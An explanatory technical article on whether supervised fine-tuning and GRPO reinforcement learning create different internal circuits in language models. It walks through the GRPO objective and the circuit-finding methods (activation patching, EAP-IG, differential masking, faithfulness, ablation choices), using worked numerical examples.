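# Whether Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Fine-Tuning Produce Different Circuits in Language Models

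## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change in a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training then adapts it to answer questions, follow instructions or work through problems. Two methods dominate post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to them, token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more probable. Here, "base model" means the model before the post-training under study, even if it had already had some instruction training.

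Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both raise a language model's score on the same mathematics test. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts carry out its computation, have begun comparing circuits to find out whether the two methods do this by the same internal means. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. The direct evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and question answering, and may not carry over to much larger models.

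### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms that later circuit research has adopted. Each token enters the network as a vector, which begins the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads work in parallel, each reading information from the stream at one token position and adding a result at another. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

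Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at the end is therefore a plain sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{l,j} a_{l,j} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Researchers write head 1 in layer 5 as L5H1, counting both from 0. Because the outputs add up, we can ask what a single head contributed. We can also speak of connections between distant parts of the model, since an MLP in layer 20 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote into the stream.

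Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. One set of its weights determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what it takes from those positions and how it writes the result. Training can change either job without changing the other.

### The supervised loss

Let $q$ be a question, $o$ an example answer and $o_t$ its token number $t$. Write $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the question and the earlier tokens. SFT minimises

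$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

averaged over the examples, where $|o|$ is the answer's length. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is largest where the example departs from what the model would have written. The source of the example does not enter the formula. When a stronger model wrote the answers the procedure goes by the name of distillation, but the loss is the same.

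### Group relative policy optimisation

The RL method in most of the circuit comparisons is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with others to the same question. It maximises an objective $J$, which is an average of the following quantity, where $i$ numbers the answers to a question and $t$ the tokens of an answer:

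$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The trainer averages this quantity over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers to each question, and finally over the questions. Each term in the formula corresponds to one step of the procedure.

For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each answer then receives a reward $r_i$. In *DeepSeekMath* a trained reward model supplied it, whereas later work on mathematics commonly uses a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

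$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, a wasted sentence as much as the decisive step.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes if the trainer makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from these changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, once a token's probability has risen by 20% in a good answer or fallen by 20% in a bad one, further change in the same direction adds nothing to the objective. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

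The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually an earlier copy of the model in training. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates for each token as

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$, which was 0.04 in that paper, sets the strength of the penalty.

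If four answers in a group receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of every token in the first and last answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the middle two. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gets advantages of about ±0.87, but the difference is not important.) If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each of the others' about −0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in the group.

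Now let all four rewards be 1, or all four 0. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing about the question. (The formula would then divide zero by zero; implementations add a small constant to the denominator or throw the group out.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a tidy general version for right-or-wrong rewards. With $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the average gradients of the right and the wrong answers' log-probabilities, and $k$ right answers out of $G$, the update from one question is

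$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The result leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous group.

Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in actual runs with groups of eight, a hard question contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for an easy one. A question that the model never gets right has no direct influence on it through the reward. SFT doesn't have this restriction, because the developer can supply a right answer that the model would never have produced.

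GRPO now has several variants. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised both divisions in the objective. Dividing by an answer's length makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers, which favours them over short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr.GRPO, removes both divisions, so the advantages in the worked group would be ±0.5. The second criticism is compatible with Bay and Yearick's formula, in which an evenly split group produces the largest update, because the extra weight is relative to Dr.GRPO. Under GRPO, a group with one right answer in eight gets about 66% of the factor that an even split gets. Under Dr.GRPO, where the factor is $\sigma^2$, it gets about 44%.

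Many runs also drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed with a learned reward model, which is reliable only near the answers it was trained on, and that a rule-based checker doesn't have this problem. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omit the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. So if RL leaves a model closer to its base, an explicit penalty for moving away from it cannot be the reason in every case.

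### One formula for both methods

The two objectives look less alike than they are. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of each, the direction in which training moves the weights, in a common form:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes token $o_t$ more probable, and it is the same for every method. Methods differ in $D$, the source of the answers, and $w_t$, the weight on each token. SFT and GRPO differ in both, and there are methods in between.

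| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | people or another model | 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | the SFT model, before this training begins | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | the model in its current state | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong |
| GRPO | the model in its current state | $\hat A_i+\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ |

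The GRPO weight applies when the model is updated once per batch. Suppose the reference model assigns a token a probability of 0.2, the current model assigns it 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.04. The KL part of the weight is then −0.02, so the token's weight is 0.98 in a right answer from the worked group and −1.02 in a wrong one. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, only the −0.02 remains, which slightly pushes the token's probability back towards the reference model's.

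On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in its current state. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored higher on two benchmarks with online rejection sampling than with offline rejection sampling, and higher still with GRPO. Accuracy, at least, improved both with sampling from the current model and with the change in weighting. The formula also shows why a simple comparison of "SFT" with "RL" is hard to interpret, because the two usually differ in both the source of the answers and the weights.

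### Four meanings of "different circuits"

If one copy of a base model is trained with SFT and another with GRPO, the claim that the two copies have different circuits could mean at least four things.

Having different circuits could mean that the circuits contain different components. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) treat the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output as nodes of a graph, and call a head emergent if it is active in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. If head L5H1 is in the SFT circuit but not in the GRPO circuit, the two circuits differ in this sense.

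The two copies could also use the same components but connect them differently. For example, L5H1 might pass its result to a head in layer 12 in one copy and directly to the output in the other. This difference would appear in a list of edges but not in a list of heads.

A third possibility is that the model keeps using the same components and connections, but they contribute more or less to its output. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated the importance of each connection in models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. In the three pairs that used GRPO or PPO, the connections mostly became stronger on average, and importance spread more evenly across them. A fourth pair, trained on preferences between ready-made answers, did not show these changes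 consistently. The earlier model in each pair had already been trained with SFT or distillation, so the study measured the effects of adding RL afterwards and did not compare RL with SFT from a common starting point.

Lastly, the same components could perform a different computation after training. A head that used to copy the first number in a sum might come to copy the second, while keeping its place in the graph and all its edges. Counting shared heads can't detect this change. Conversely, a head may do the same thing in the base model as it does after training, but too weakly to be included in the base model's circuit. It would then be counted as emergent even though its function isn't new.

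A change in the weights does not settle any of the four. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Weights throughout the network would differ, but every component would perform the same function. Training is unlikely to produce a pure rotation, but the example shows that the distance between two models' weights does not measure how much their mechanisms differ. A small change in weights can also matter if it turns a head's attention from one token to another.

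A changed answer also doesn't show that training produced a different circuit. Suppose the logit for "12" is 2.0, with one head contributing 0.5 of it, and the logit for "15" is 2.1. If training makes that head's output 1.3 times as strong, the logit for "12" rises to 2.15 and the model's preferred answer changes from "15" to "12". Training has not added or removed any heads or connections, and the head still computes what it did before.

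Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a model of 3 billion parameters on science questions. The RL version's output probabilities lay further from the base model's than the SFT version's did, but its circuit kept more of the base model's heads. The RL run started from the SFT model, so the result doesn't cleanly compare the two methods, but it does show that a larger change in outputs can accompany a smaller change in the circuit. Equal accuracy is no better a guide to whether two models have similar circuits, since they can reach it by different means.

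### Two rival expectations

On one view, RL sharpens what is already in the model while SFT overwrites it, and some of the evidence for this is behavioural. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after RL by sampling many answers per question. RL raised the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, but not the share on which at least one answer was right. The paper suggests that RL made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, but adds that the result may be partly due to its choice of training questions and simple sampling method. Liu and colleagues found that all the base models they tested could solve some mathematics problems before any RL.

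Rojas Nunez and colleagues apply this view to circuits. SFT appears to overwrite parts of the base circuit under strong pressure from the new task, while RL reuses it. Park and colleagues similarly see GRPO, an RL method, as making few, targeted changes to existing pathways. In their comparisons, however, SFT adds many lasting attention heads, and distillation mostly extends the existing circuitry instead of replacing it. Both groups contrast SFT with RL, but they disagree about whether SFT overwrites parts of the base circuit or adds to it.

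The rival view is that both methods produce the same mechanism. Its best theoretical support comes from *RL in Name Only?* by Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025). They argue that when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, and is shared equally across the answer's tokens, GRPO amounts to a repeated form of SFT in which the model samples answers, the answers are checked, and the model is trained towards the right ones and away from the wrong ones. In their experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, this procedure performed about as well as GRPO. However, it trains on the model's own answers, including wrong ones, whereas in ordinary SFT a person or a stronger model writes the examples. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning as such produces a special kind of mechanism, but a much weaker reason to expect ordinary SFT and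 GRPO to produce the same one.

The two views imply different circuits. If RL sharpens and SFT overwrites, the RL circuit should keep nearly all of the heads in the base model's circuit and add few, while the SFT circuit should lose many. If both methods arrive at the same mechanism, the heads they add to the base circuit should also match. Sharing heads from the base circuit is only weak evidence for this second view, because both models started with them.

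## How is a circuit found in a trained model?

Researchers find a circuit by replacing the output of one component while the model runs, without changing the weights, and measuring how much the model's answer changes. If the answer changes a lot, the component is a candidate for the circuit. Methods differ mainly in what they replace the output with and whether they measure the effect or only estimate it.

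### Activation patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the example that researchers commonly use to test later methods. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

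Activation patching needs a second, corrupted prompt that keeps the form of the first but removes the information that determines the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. On the paper's sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.80 for the clean prompts and 0.03 for the corrupted ones.

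The experimenter then runs the model three times. The first run uses the clean prompt and saves the output of every head. The second uses the corrupted prompt and records the logit difference. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one chosen head with the output saved from the clean run. If this restores some of the preference for "Mary", the head carries information that the task needs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

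$$\text{effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For instance, if patching one head raised the logit difference from 0.03 to 0.78, its effect would be 0.75/3.77, or about 0.2. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted output into a clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call the restoring version denoising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The results can disagree. Suppose a later component gives the right answer only when heads A and B both supply clean information. Restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing, because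 B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run ruins the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A does no harm because B still supplies clean information. Patching single heads in only one direction will therefore miss some that matter.

Patching a whole head also doesn't show where its output goes. A head may affect the answer directly or through another head. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing what the head sends along one chosen connection, while every other component receives its normal output. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the contribution of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the three main name-copying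 heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda instead patched whole heads and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three. Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that determine where the name-copying heads attend, and continued, with a good deal of manual work, until they had 26 heads in seven groups.

### Edge attribution patching

Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Testing each one by intervening on it directly takes at least one model run per edge for every prompt, and the number of edges rises much faster than the number of heads. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these interventions at once.

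Because the residual stream is a sum, corrupting only the edge from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ shifts $v$'s input by exactly $z'_u-z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. For a small shift, the change in the loss is approximately the shift multiplied by the gradient:

$$\Delta L\approx(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of $v$'s input. (The loss is the task measure with its sign reversed, and nothing is being trained.) A run on the clean prompt gives every $z_u$, a run on the corrupted prompt gives every $z'_u$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Scoring an edge then takes only a dot product of two vectors.

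EAP can be inaccurate because the gradient describes the loss only near the clean prompt, and the corrupted activation may be far away. For example, the toy loss $L(z)=\min(z,1)$ rises with $z$ up to 1 and is flat afterwards. If the clean value of $z$ is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, corrupting the input changes the loss from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $z=2$ is 0, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna and colleagues fix this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. With five steps, the toy example uses the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.8. With 25 steps, the estimate would be 0.96.

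In a real model the combined method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two whole prompts and reruns the model on each blend. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues chose five, having found that any number above two gave similar results. A cruder version, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts alone, did about as well on five of their six tasks. (In the toy example it gives exactly 1, but only because of where the bend happens to lie.) Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from looking anywhere other than the clean prompt, rather than from an accurate integral.

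EAP-IG can also measure the effect with the KL divergence between the model's clean output and its output after the intervention, which works for any text. A logit difference needs a specified right answer and a specified wrong one, which an open-ended solution to a mathematics problem doesn't have. Plain EAP can't use the KL divergence because the two outputs are identical at the clean prompt, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

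In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patching on all six tasks, higher than plain EAP's. But the errors were still large. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. Hanna and colleagues repeated the work in models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. EAP-IG again did at least as well as EAP, but real patching would have taken too much compute to use as a check. At the size of the models in the post-training comparisons, this evidence supports EAP-IG as a better estimate than EAP but doesn't show how close it comes to the true effects.

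The simplest way to turn edge scores into a circuit is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, then discard any component left without a path from the input or to the output. But on a task where the model must choose between "is" and "are", plain EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. This left so many selected components without input that pruning deleted entire circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search that starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They aim to keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance.

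### Differential binary masking

EAP-IG scores each edge separately. Rojas Nunez and colleagues use differential binary masking (DBM), which searches for a set of heads that together perform the task.

Each training example consists of an original prompt, a source prompt and a target answer. Every head $h$ has a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1, and while the model reads the original prompt, the method replaces the head's output with a blend:

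$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

At $m_h=0$ the head behaves normally, and at $m_h=1$ it passes on what it computed for the source prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid x,\tilde a)+\lambda\sum_h m_h$$

The first term rewards masks that make the target answer more probable. The second is a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ for every head swapped in completely. If $\lambda$ were 0.01, swapping in a head would improve the objective only if it raised the log-probability of the target by more than 0.01, given the other masks. As training goes on, the method pushes the masks towards 0 or 1, and the heads whose masks end near 1 form the circuit.

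Rojas Nunez and colleagues build these examples from chemistry questions by swapping the answer key, the molecule or the type of task. The choice of swap affects how to interpret the circuit. For example, two prompts might contain the same multiple-choice question, with the right answer listed under A in one and C in the other. Heads that change the model's answer from A to C carry information about which letter is right, but they may not be the heads that process the chemistry, which is the same in both prompts.

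Because DBM tests heads in combination, it can find a group whose members do little on their own. But it can miss duplicates, because the penalty favours keeping only one of two heads that carry the same information. Which one survives may depend on accidents of the mask training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods which learn masks usually find sparser circuits than patching does, but that randomness and settings such as the learning rate can affect the result. Rojas Nunez and colleagues learn the masks separately for each model, so part of the difference between two circuits could come from the mask training rather than the post-training.

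The methods also return different things:

| Method | How it tests | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | real interventions, one component at a time | an effect for each head or MLP |
| Path patching | real interventions, one connection at a time | an effect for each connection tested |
| EAP-IG | an estimate for all edges together | a score for each edge |
| DBM | a mask trained over all heads jointly | a mask value for each head, and no edges |

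An edge method such as EAP-IG can also produce a list of heads, by counting every head with at least one edge in the circuit. This list may differ from one produced by a method that selects heads directly, such as DBM, because the two methods use different criteria. Suppose a head has ten outgoing edges that score 0.05 each, and the circuit keeps only edges above 0.1. The head is excluded, although its estimated total effect is 0.5, while another head with a single edge of 0.2 is included. If training combined the first head's weak connections into one strong one, the head would appear to have emerged even if its total effect had not changed.

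### Faithfulness

Whatever method proposed it, a circuit needs a check. The usual one is faithfulness: run the model with only the circuit intact, and see how much of the behaviour remains. Hanna and colleagues give the model a clean prompt but let every edge outside the circuit carry its corrupted value. If $m$ is the performance that results, $b$ the whole model's performance on clean prompts and $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones, then

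$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

With the IOI averages of 3.80 and 0.03, a circuit that gives a logit difference of 3.20 has a faithfulness of 3.17/3.77, or 0.84.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues divide the circuit's performance by the model's, $F(C\mid M)/F(M)$, without a corrupted baseline. The two formulas nearly agree for IOI, where the baseline is close to zero, but they can differ greatly on other tasks. On a task about gender stereotypes, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 0.88 on clean prompts and −3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with an average logit difference of 0 on this task would have a faithfulness of 0.79 by the first formula and 0 by the second. Comparing faithfulness values from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines faithfulness.

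A circuit's faithfulness can also exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, that lower the logit of the name they attend to. They speculate that such heads help the model hedge, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Suppose three heads contribute 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 to a logit difference of 3.0, and the corrupted baseline is zero. A circuit with only the first two heads has a logit difference of 3.5, so its faithfulness is 3.5/3.0, or about 1.17.

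Rojas Nunez and colleagues report faithfulness between 1.02 and 1.12 for the circuits in their three models, and take this as confirmation that the circuits recover the models' behaviour. The figures suggest that the chosen heads are sufficient. But a value of 1.12 matches the model no better than 0.88 would, and it may mean that the circuit omits heads that lower the probability of the target. DBM's objective makes this likely, since swapping in such a head only adds to the loss. If post-training mainly strengthened or weakened these heads, a comparison of the two circuits could miss the change. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score to keep the negative ones, and warn that one of their circuits might perform unusually well because it is missing negative edges.

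High faithfulness does not make a circuit unique. The whole model has a faithfulness of 1, and many of its subgraphs may too. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimality, meaning it contains no irrelevant ones. Their own circuit failed the hardest of their tests. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and few are sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

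### What should replace a component's output?

Experimenters remove a component by replacing its output, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the component's output on a corrupted prompt, as in the noising experiments above.

A head's output along some direction might be 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on average. Zero ablation would then change the output by 6, mean ablation by 1 and counterfactual ablation by 2. If later components depend on a constant input of about 5, zero ablation may severely damage the model's performance even though the head carries very little information about the task. Wang and colleagues think this is probably why zero ablation produced noisy results in their experiments.

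If zeroing a head's output ruins performance, the trained model depends on that head outputting something, but the output may not carry information specific to the task. Park and colleagues test emergent heads this way. A drop in the score shows that the heads matter, but not that they carry out reasoning. *reward-lens* (2026) notes that zeroing has the advantage of not needing a matching pair of prompts.

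Damage from mean ablation is more informative because it shows that the model uses the variation around the average. The experimenter must choose the prompts carefully, since the average preserves anything constant across them. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names.

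Counterfactual ablation gives the most specific result. If the model loses the right answer when the head is corrupted, information about the difference between the two prompts passes through that head. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the method both for this precision and because the substituted values come from real text, so they are less likely to push the model into a state it never normally enters. Zhang and Nanda found that random noise is a poor substitute for a real corrupted prompt. When they measured the probability of the right name, they found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name by swapping names, but only two by adding noise to the embeddings. Noise also made one head that Wang and colleagues had found helpful appear harmful.

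None of these ablations proves that a circuit is the only mechanism behind a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an intervention can change behaviour through one set of components while another set would serve just as well. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying names only when the main ones stop, so a main head can look unimportant when it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups recover about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

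### When the two models write different answers

Patching and DBM both identify components that explain a difference between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This will find components that register which politician the sentence is about, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, since that is true of both prompts. They conclude that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts used.

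Studying only one model limits how far researchers can generalise. Comparing a model before and after training can show a difference that training did not cause. Post-training changes how a model writes as well as how well it solves problems. In the study by Park and colleagues, a baseline model's answer might open with "To determine the molecular", and a distilled model's with "Okay, so I have this problem". They use an opening each model wrote itself for its clean prompt and the other model's opening for its corrupted prompt, so the clean and corrupted prompts are swapped between the two models.

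Suppose we applied this procedure to two identical copies of one model, with a different opening as each copy's clean prompt. A perfect comparison would find no difference. But EAP-IG with the KL divergence measures how far the output moves from the clean output, and the two copies would have different clean outputs. Their edge scores would generally differ, and some heads could count as emergent even though neither copy had been trained further. (With a fixed logit difference and many steps, swapping the prompts would only reverse the signs of the scores.) If the openings also differ in style, some of the heads found may respond to a chatty tone rather than to mathematics. Park and colleagues acknowledge that circuits based on prompts need a precise setup.

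Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same clean and corrupted prompts for both models. Any difference between the circuits must then come from the models or from instability in the method that found them. But the text will suit one model better than the other. A base model continuing a distilled model's long output is processing text it would rarely write, so the circuit found there may not be the one it uses for its own answers. The base model may also fail the task, which makes faithfulness hard to measure. If it performs only 0.2 better on clean prompts than on corrupted ones, an error of 0.1 in measuring the circuit's performance changes the faithfulness score by 0.5. Researchers can keep only the questions that both models answer correctly, but that leaves the easier questions, where training made the least difference.

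If each model gets its own prompts instead, each circuit describes what that model really does when it solves the problem. This may be the better choice for understanding a single trained model, but it makes the effects of the prompt impossible to separate from those of the training. It also makes patching harder, because patching usually matches activations by position, and two answers written by different models seldom have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to leave out every corruption that changed the length of the prompt.

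Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this. Rojas Nunez and colleagues score answers supplied with the question, so the models don't have to write any. The circuit then covers the choice of an answer, and writing a long solution may depend on other heads. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. It computes gradients on several paraphrases of the same prompt and keeps the directions they share, on the reasoning that these reflect the task and the rest reflects wording. On twelve tasks the method did about as well as the EAP family or better, but the models were GPT-2 small and one with 160 million parameters, far smaller than those in the post-training comparisons. The method would also still need a target answer, so the experimenter would have to decide whose answer to use.

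Running both models on both sets of prompts separates the effects of training and prompts more directly, but it requires finding four circuits instead of two. Suppose L5H1 is in the trained model's circuit on the trained model's prompts but missing from the base model's circuit on the base model's prompts. If L5H1 is in the base model's circuit on the trained model's prompts, the prompts explain the difference. If it is missing from the base model's circuit on both sets and present in the trained model's circuit on both, training is the better explanation.

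## How are circuit parts counted, and how much overlap would chance give?

Comparisons of training methods often rely on counting how many attention heads stay in the circuit after training, how many leave and how many enter. These counts depend on choices the researcher makes after scoring the components. Any two sets of heads from the same model will also tend to share some members by chance.

### What determines the number of heads

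Once EAP-IG or a similar method has scored every component, the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried several on five models of about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, ranking attention heads and MLPs in a single list. For two-digit addition, their EAP-IG circuits contained these average numbers of attention heads:

| Share of components kept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
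|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 42.0 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 21.2 | 112.0 | 202.5 |
| 30% | 45.1 | 182.0 | 321.4 |

Nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLPs rank above its attention heads, so a circuit includes many heads only after it has taken in nearly all the MLPs. A researcher who kept the top 10% of components would conclude that the model does addition with almost no attention heads, but keeping 30% would put 45 heads in the circuit.

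The type of cut-off matters as well as its level. A circuit defined as the top 5% of edges is the same size before and after training. But if training spreads importance more evenly over the edges, as Zhang, Hao and colleagues found in models trained with GRPO or PPO, a circuit built by adding edges until it recovers 85% of the model's performance will probably need more of them after training, and a researcher may report the extra heads as emergent. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, guard against this by reporting results for the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

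With an edge method, the rule of counting every head that has at least one edge in the circuit favours heads with many edges. A head in an early layer can send its output to nearly every later component, while a head in the last layer has few places left to send it. If 1% of all edges entered the circuit at random, a head with 400 outgoing edges would have a 98% chance of being the source of at least one, and a head with 100 would have a 63% chance. A rule based on outgoing edges therefore tilts the count towards early layers. (One based on incoming edges tilts it the other way.)

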